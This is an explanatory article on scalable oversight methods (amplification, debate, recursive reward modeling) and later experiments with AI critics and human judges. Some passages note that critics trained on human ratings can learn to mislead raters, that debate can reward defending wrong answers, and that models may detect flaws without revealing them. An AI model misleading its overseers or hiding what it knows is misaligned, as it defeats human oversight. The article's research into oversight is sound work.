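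A narrower version of the framework would include only methods in which the goal comes from human judgment and the agent helps to extend that judgment. It would exclude AlphaGo Zero and models trained on answer keys but keep recursive reward modeling and imitating expert reasoning. It would also keep debate, if training on a judge's verdict counts as training from an amplified system. However, this narrower version doesn't match Christiano's definition, which doesn't require a person.

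### Whether they share an algorithm

The October 2018 paper supports the claim that the proposals share an algorithm, because it treats imitation and reward as two ways to train X. On this view, a programmer could turn an imitative system into something like recursive reward modeling by replacing one component.

But as in the bridge example, that component determines both what the agent learns and how it can fail. This is a good reason to treat the methods as different algorithms, and in 2020 Hubinger analyzed iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as separate proposals.

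Some pairs of proposals are much more alike. Imitating expert reasoning is nearly the same procedure as the October 2018 experiments. Recursive reward modeling is nearly the same as the 2017 scheme, except in what the overseer must be able to do.

Leike also saw a difference in purpose. He told the Future of Life Institute that the work at OpenAI and Ought shared a lot of structure with his own, but mostly aimed at systems that answer questions. His team wanted to train agents that act, for instance by looking something up online and then writing an email.

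Irving's interview suggests that this difference is smaller than it looks. A system that answers questions can also control an agent if someone keeps asking it, "What is the best action to take next?" Writing a 100,000-word book this way would be slow, because each word would need its own debate. Instead, two debaters could each write a whole book and then debate which is better. If one book has a malicious argument in the middle, the other debater only has to point to that passage. Question answering can therefore cover long tasks in principle, although training an agent to act might still be more efficient or work better.

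### Whether they are the same bet

All of the proposals need people to be able to judge something directly. Leike describes a tree of agents that help to train other agents, and says it must have a bottom level where a person can look at what is going on and give feedback. He thought moral philosophy might not have such a level. A user could judge whether a book on ethics is original or interesting, but it's much harder to say what would count as evidence that its conclusions are right. If people's judgments at the bottom level are unreliable, neither imitating experts nor debate would solve the problem.

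This and the proposals' reliance on splitting up problems are the best argument that they are one bet. It gives Wei Dai some reason to be disappointed.

Irving's examples show why one of the proposals might still fail when another doesn't. In a well-known type of experiment, researchers sent employers pairs of résumés identical except for the name, and applicants with white-sounding names got more replies than those with Black-sounding names. Suppose people use amplification to decide whom to hire, and split the question into parts about education and experience. If none of them realizes they might be biased, nobody will ask whether the name affected the decision. In a debate, one of the agents could point out the bias.

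The opposite can happen when the important fact is hard to find. Suppose one debater claims that there are no black swans, when exactly one exists. The other debater could win immediately by pointing to it, but if they aren't capable enough to find it, the first debater wins with a false claim. A large team of helpers who each search one area might find it.

A rough calculation shows how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that people can split up and judge the most important problems. If they can't, all three of amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling fail. If they can, each method has an independent 50 percent chance of working:

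| How the methods' chances are related | Chance that at least one of the three works |
|---|---|
| They all work or all fail | 30% |
| They share one assumption | 52.5% |
| They are fully independent | 65.7% |

Each method has a 30 percent chance of working in every row. With these invented numbers, the shared assumption removes a bit more than a third of the benefit of having three independent methods. The real loss could be much larger, because the proposals also share human judges and similar models. But working on more than one can still be worthwhile even if they aren't independent.

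### Origin and credit

Amplification strongly influenced debate. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he came up with debate by thinking about amplification and talking to Christiano. Harth's 2020 introduction to both methods also describes debate as inspired by iterated amplification.

Irving also credited AlphaGo, so even debate, the proposal with the clearest debt to Christiano, needed an idea from elsewhere. He had been imagining an agent that answers questions, a second module that explains the answers, and a third that explains the explanations. For a long time this seemed ridiculous to him, because the chain had no clear end and would probably be inefficient. AlphaGo's success suggested a better version, in which the second module looks for flaws in the answer and the third looks for flaws in those objections. This turns the chain into a game with a winner and a loser, and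 machine learning was already very good at such games.

The origin of recursive reward modeling is less clear. Christiano published a similar scheme first, and the teams were in close contact. But Leike's team thought amplification meant something else while developing their method, which would be odd if they had taken it from Christiano's work on amplification. Christiano thought they had arrived at it mostly independently. The evidence supports giving Christiano priority for the basic idea, but it doesn't show that DeepMind got the idea from him.

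Christiano hoped his framework hadn't made it too much harder for others to get credit for ideas that happened to fit it. He hadn't meant it as "flag planting", or claiming an area of research for himself, and said he hadn't done the kind of work that would justify such a claim. But he thought it had probably been naive to expect people to separate the analysis from a claim to credit unless he was much more careful.

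In Wei Dai's question, for example, the phrase "Paul's agenda" makes it sound as if DeepMind's researchers were carrying out Christiano's plan, although they had set out their own assumptions, listed the obstacles and designed a program of experiments. Recursive reward modeling can be an instance of iterated amplification without being Christiano's project, just as a new proof by induction doesn't belong to whoever first described induction.

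## How later research has combined and classified the proposals

Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, and he and Christiano managed a team there that trained a language model to summarize whole novels. The team described its method as a version of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling.

### Summarizing novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, worked mostly with fiction, and their training books averaged more than 100,000 words. They estimated that feedback from people who first read the whole book would cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

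A fixed program splits up the task. In an example with rounded numbers, the program cuts a 120,000-word novel into 120 passages of 1,000 words, and the model summarizes each passage in 100 words. The program then joins these summaries in groups of ten, and the model summarizes each of the 12 groups in 100 words. Finally, the model summarizes the resulting 1,200 words. Someone who rates the final summary only has to compare it with those 1,200 words.

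Versions of GPT-3 first learned to summarize by imitating summaries that people wrote. The team then used people's comparisons of the models' summaries for ordinary reward modeling. The splitting involved no learning. The reward for each summary depended only on that summary, not on what happened higher up the tree. In that respect the method is closer to what Hubinger calls approval-based amplification than to recursive reward modeling.

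Wu and colleagues call their summarization method a specific kind of iterated amplification, except that the task is split in a fixed way and training starts from the smallest pieces. They say it also counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher-level ones.

The experiment also differs from the 2018 proposals in two ways. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so the team never trained a model to summarize a whole book directly, as X learns to answer an eight-step permutation question without subquestions. The rater's help is also less independent than in the fantasy novel example, because the lower-level summaries that help the rater are also the model's only source. If one of them is wrong, a final summary that repeats the mistake will look accurate to the rater.

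In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's "hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only that passage and wrote that he wanted to marry her. A rater higher up the tree who didn't know the book would have no reason to object. Keeping the whole tree lets a suspicious rater trace the claim back to the original text.

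The team tested the finished system on the 40 most popular books of 2020 from the website Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent, but its average was well below that of the human writers. The model summaries often read like lists of events. A version trained only by imitation summarized Barack Obama's memoir and abruptly introduced a woman named Laura who has cancer.

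Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulate as summaries are combined. Training at the higher levels of the tree was also difficult. A model trained only on the opening of each book (10 to 13 passages and one summary that combines them) did about as well as one trained on all levels.

The experiment provides some evidence on whether imitation or reward needs more human effort, a question Leike and colleagues had left open. In a test with a smaller model on single passages, training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons worked significantly better than training on 20,000 written summaries. A comparison took a third as long as writing a summary, so the mix needed about two thirds as much human time. With half as much data, the two approaches did equally well.

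Wu and colleagues were not sure that better training would solve every problem. A chapter summary may leave out a detail in a mystery novel that only becomes important 200 pages later, or hints of love or resentment that are each too small to include but build up over time. Ought had the same trouble with movie reviews. Because people can read a novel, the experiment is also only weak evidence about work they would never understand.

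### Models that point out flaws

The helpers in the book experiment summarize, but in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried helpers that criticize, like the one in Leike's planning example that looks for weaknesses. William Saunders had joined OpenAI by then, and Leike was a co-author.

The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a story describes a quiet king called Steve who does all the work himself, and a summary places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique of this summary is that the setting is a video game, since the king is Steve from Minecraft.

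One model learned to write summaries and critiques by imitating people. The researchers then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50 percent more flaws than those who worked alone.

People might have accepted critiques that were wrong, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with help. The writers judged 73 percent of the unaided criticisms and 71 percent of the aided ones to be valid, so the extra criticisms weren't mostly mistaken. Still, people with help missed more than half of the hidden flaws in a task that took about ten minutes.

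The experiment covered about half of a round of recursive reward modeling. It tested whether a helper improves the evaluation, but the researchers didn't train a new summarizer on the improved evaluations. They suggested doing that next, and then training critics of critics. Their critics had learned only by imitation, so their training didn't reward them for impressing the rater, but they were also unlikely to notice anything that no person would have noticed.

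A helper is only useful if it mentions the flaws it detects. To check whether a model does this, Saunders and colleagues had one write two summaries and chose the better one in two ways. One used the model's estimates of which summary was more likely to be flawed, and the other used people's judgments of how serious the model's critiques of each summary were. The estimates led to better choices, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The model may therefore have detected flaws that it didn't explain, or it may only have recognized a writing style that often goes with mistakes. On sums and reading tests, the critiques worked better than the estimates.

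Dividing an evaluation into parts may also not make it simpler. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging the plan raises complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the climate.

In 2024 another OpenAI team that included Leike used human feedback to train critics that look for bugs in code. People who saw the critiques caught more bugs than people who didn't, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people working with the critics did no better than the critics alone.

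### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the hypothesis that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that this holds at every further level. A critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question and gives an answer with reasons. A critic at the next level reads both answers and two such critiques, and so on.

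The first experiment used 32 college graduates and no AI. On math questions from Chinese high school exams, people got 66 percent right when they answered directly, 83 percent as critics, 91 percent as critics of critics and 94 percent one level higher. But each level takes more work, and the highest takes about as much as seven separate answers. A majority vote among seven answers was right 86 percent of the time, so voting would have produced about 70 percent of the improvement from 66 to 94 percent. The last step, from 91 to 94 percent, amounts to two questions out of 64.

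The same people then judged an AI model that was better than they were at the tasks. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba:

| What people read before answering | Math: people | Math: the AI work they read last | English: people | English: the AI work they read last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8 | – | 34.4 | – |
| The AI's answers | 68.8 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 65.6 |
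| Also its critiques | 70.3 | 61.7 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| Also its critiques of critiques | 65.6 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 68.0 |

Reading the AI's answers made people much more accurate, and they usually did slightly better than the AI. The higher levels had no consistent effect. This is decent evidence that people can improve on the work of a stronger model, but weak evidence that longer chains of critiques help.

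The method mostly failed without people. Wen and colleagues gave hard questions to Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model. As a critic reading two answers, it was right 98 percent of the time when both answers were right, 56 percent when one was, and 1 percent when neither was. It could barely tell a right answer from a wrong one, and it almost never rejected a mistake that both answers contained. Models have improved a lot since then, but any chain made of copies of one model can fail to reject mistakes that the copies share.

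One response is to train the reward model on whether its critiques are correct as well as on its verdicts, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does. This requires good critiques written by people, which are difficult and expensive to collect.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment that measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the AI, but all four methods worked less often as the AI became stronger.

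### Where debate belongs

Researchers have classified the proposals in several ways, and they disagree most about debate. Issa Rice, who was trying to find a small set of properties that would distinguish all the recursive approaches, asked about this in an online discussion. One answer used two properties, which were what it would take to carry out an approach and whether the system learns to do tasks or to provide good rewards:

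| | What it would take | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| HCH | Infinite computation | To do tasks |
| Factored cognition | People, very slowly | To do tasks |
| Factored evaluation | People, very slowly | To provide rewards |
| Iterated amplification | Machine learning | To do tasks |
| Recursive reward modeling | Machine learning | To provide rewards |

"Factored evaluation" is the hypothesis that a tree of people could provide a good reward for any task, even one they couldn't do themselves. The answer left debate out of the scheme because debate isn't really recursive, though it still depends on factored cognition.

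The table usefully separates ideas from training methods, but its distinction between iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling is less reliable. Rice objected that amplification can also learn from rewards, and the person who had answered agreed, saying the table covered only the imitative version. Christiano usually had reinforcement learning in mind, and if the table described that version, the two methods would belong in the same row.

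*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) groups self-critique, amplification and recursive reward modeling as methods in which people supervise a model with help from a critic, and supervise the critic in the same way. It puts debate in a separate category because debate sometimes rewards a model for misleading people, such as when the model has to defend a wrong answer.

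This distinction helps predict how the methods can fail. But the description fits recursive reward modeling much better than the 2018 amplification experiments, which had no critic. It also makes the family of methods look safer than it is, because a critic trained on people's ratings can itself learn to mislead them.

Wen and colleagues instead think recursive critique resembles debate more than it resembles splitting up tasks, because it follows one line of argument in depth rather than solving every part of the problem. Unlike debate, recursive critique doesn't need a winner, and the judge can reject both sides.

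Google DeepMind groups all of these methods under "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the goal as feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. This is close to the "enlightened judgment" that Christiano wanted HCH to define. Jain and colleagues explain that the more common name, "scalable oversight", can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

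The DeepMind plan presents the methods as a series, each addressing a problem with the one before. If people can't easily demonstrate a task, they can rate the AI's attempts. If the attempts are too hard to rate, another AI can criticize them. If the criticism is too hard to check, an AI can criticize that too, and the result is debate. For example, a lawyer would need a long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but can quickly judge an objection to a few lines of it.

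Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling follow under a separate heading. The plan describes them as similar to each other and as having a lot in common with debate. The difficulty it identifies in amplification is that a person at first has to combine the answers to the subquestions. In recursive reward modeling, the difficulty is that someone has to decide which simpler problems to train the helpers on.

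Brown-Cohen and colleagues group the methods by a shared weakness: many recursive approaches are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. None of these classifications is wrong, but the ones based on incentives and weaknesses are more useful for finding out what could go wrong than one based on a common purpose.

### Conflicting accounts of recursive reward modeling

Recent papers give conflicting descriptions of recursive reward modeling. Mai and colleagues write that it removes people from the loop entirely after the first round, but in the same sentence they describe a weaker AI that helps a user give feedback to a stronger one. In the original proposal, the user evaluates results in every round.

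Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe recursive reward modeling as a series of increasingly capable reward models that help to train increasingly powerful systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a hierarchy in which a higher-level model supervises each reward model. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities, defines it as splitting a task into parts that are easier to reward.

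The differences are easier to see with the agent that writes a fantasy novel:

| Account | Where the novelist's reward comes from |
|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues (2018) | A reward model that learns from the user, who has help from earlier agents |
| Mai and colleagues | Another AI, with no person involved after the first round |
| Recchia and colleagues | One of a series of increasingly capable reward models |
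| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | A reward model under a higher-level model, with human judgment at the top |
| *Expert Survey* | Easier rewards for parts of the work, such as chapters |

The version without people probably came about because Leike and colleagues expected users to delegate more over time, and a user who delegated everything would end up with the version Mai and colleagues describe. But the original safety argument relies on the user's judgment in each round. Suppose the first helper learns to overrate violent scenes. In the original version, the user may notice this when judging the novel, but if the helper trains the novelist on its own, nobody has a chance to notice. Mai and colleagues present human involvement as an advantage of their own method, so their comparison depends on reading recursive reward modeling as the version without people.

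*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as ways to break hard evaluation problems into simpler ones. This description fits recursive reward modeling but not the 2018 amplification experiments, in which the expert, H, split up the question and nobody evaluated the answer.

Jain and colleagues list iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among the techniques that researchers have proposed "but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". The book experiment seems to contradict this, because summarizing novels is a realistic task and Saunders and colleagues call the experiment a variant of recursive reward modeling.

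The statement is easier to defend if it means the complete proposals, since the book experiment left out parts of both. A fairer statement is that researchers have tested simplified versions on one or two realistic tasks.

### What Leike and Christiano said later

In 2023 Leike told Filan that scalable oversight was a portfolio of ways to use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks, and listed debate, recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification as typical examples. He expected AI to do perhaps 99.9 percent of alignment research eventually, but wanted people to stay in the loop even then.

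He wanted to use these methods to align an AI researcher of roughly human ability, which would then work out how to align a more capable successor, and so on. The plan has the same inductive form as the 2018 proposals, but he expected the eventual solution for superintelligence to look quite different from current techniques, perhaps with some kind of formal guarantee.

Leike also relied on a form of factored cognition. He wanted to give the automated researcher small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, so that it wouldn't need long-term goals. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that the instructions could include the broader goals, and that people could reward a suggestion because it looked promising, without waiting for the project to finish. Rewarding suggestions this way is very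 close to approval-based amplification. Leike thought the resulting loss of capability was acceptable because the AI only had to be useful to OpenAI and didn't have to compete with other products.

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote the Alignment Research Center's first technical report, on a problem that critics and debaters don't solve: how to find out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Saunders and colleagues cite the report when they concede that their approach can't expose a problem the model is unable to put into words. They say this may be a core difficulty of alignment. If so, none of the 2018 proposals is enough without some way to examine the model's internals.

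### How much the help helps

Developers in 2026 often train language models on feedback from other models as well as from people. Full chains of helpers are much rarer than single helpers, such as OpenAI's automated code reviewer and the critics in DeepMind's debate training, so it matters how much one helper improves a person's judgment.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave people questions they couldn't answer reliably on their own, along with a chatbot that often made mistakes. People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored without it. These results are encouraging, but they come from only four people for each of two tasks.

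Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found a less impressive explanation. On factual questions, people who kept talking to the chatbot after its first reply were less likely to be right. Participants could have beaten the chatbot just by answering the questions they already knew and trusting it on the rest. That strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people to answer questions outside their expertise. A version of GPT-4 got 75 percent of these questions right. Some people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped them when the model's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people checked the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

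Jain and colleagues had more success at Google DeepMind by giving people only the cases where the AI was unsure. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by the company's chatbot. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

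The researchers then tried several kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Search results and selected quotes worked best, raising overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. Adding the AI's explanations and verdicts made people rely on it too much when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides, as in a simple debate, had no significant effect on accuracy. In recursive reward modeling, a helper might either collect facts for the user or assess the work itself, and this evidence favors collecting facts. However, the fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people may have less to add to a current model.

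As people got better at the task, the search results and quotes stopped helping them, and the AI's verdicts made them less accurate.
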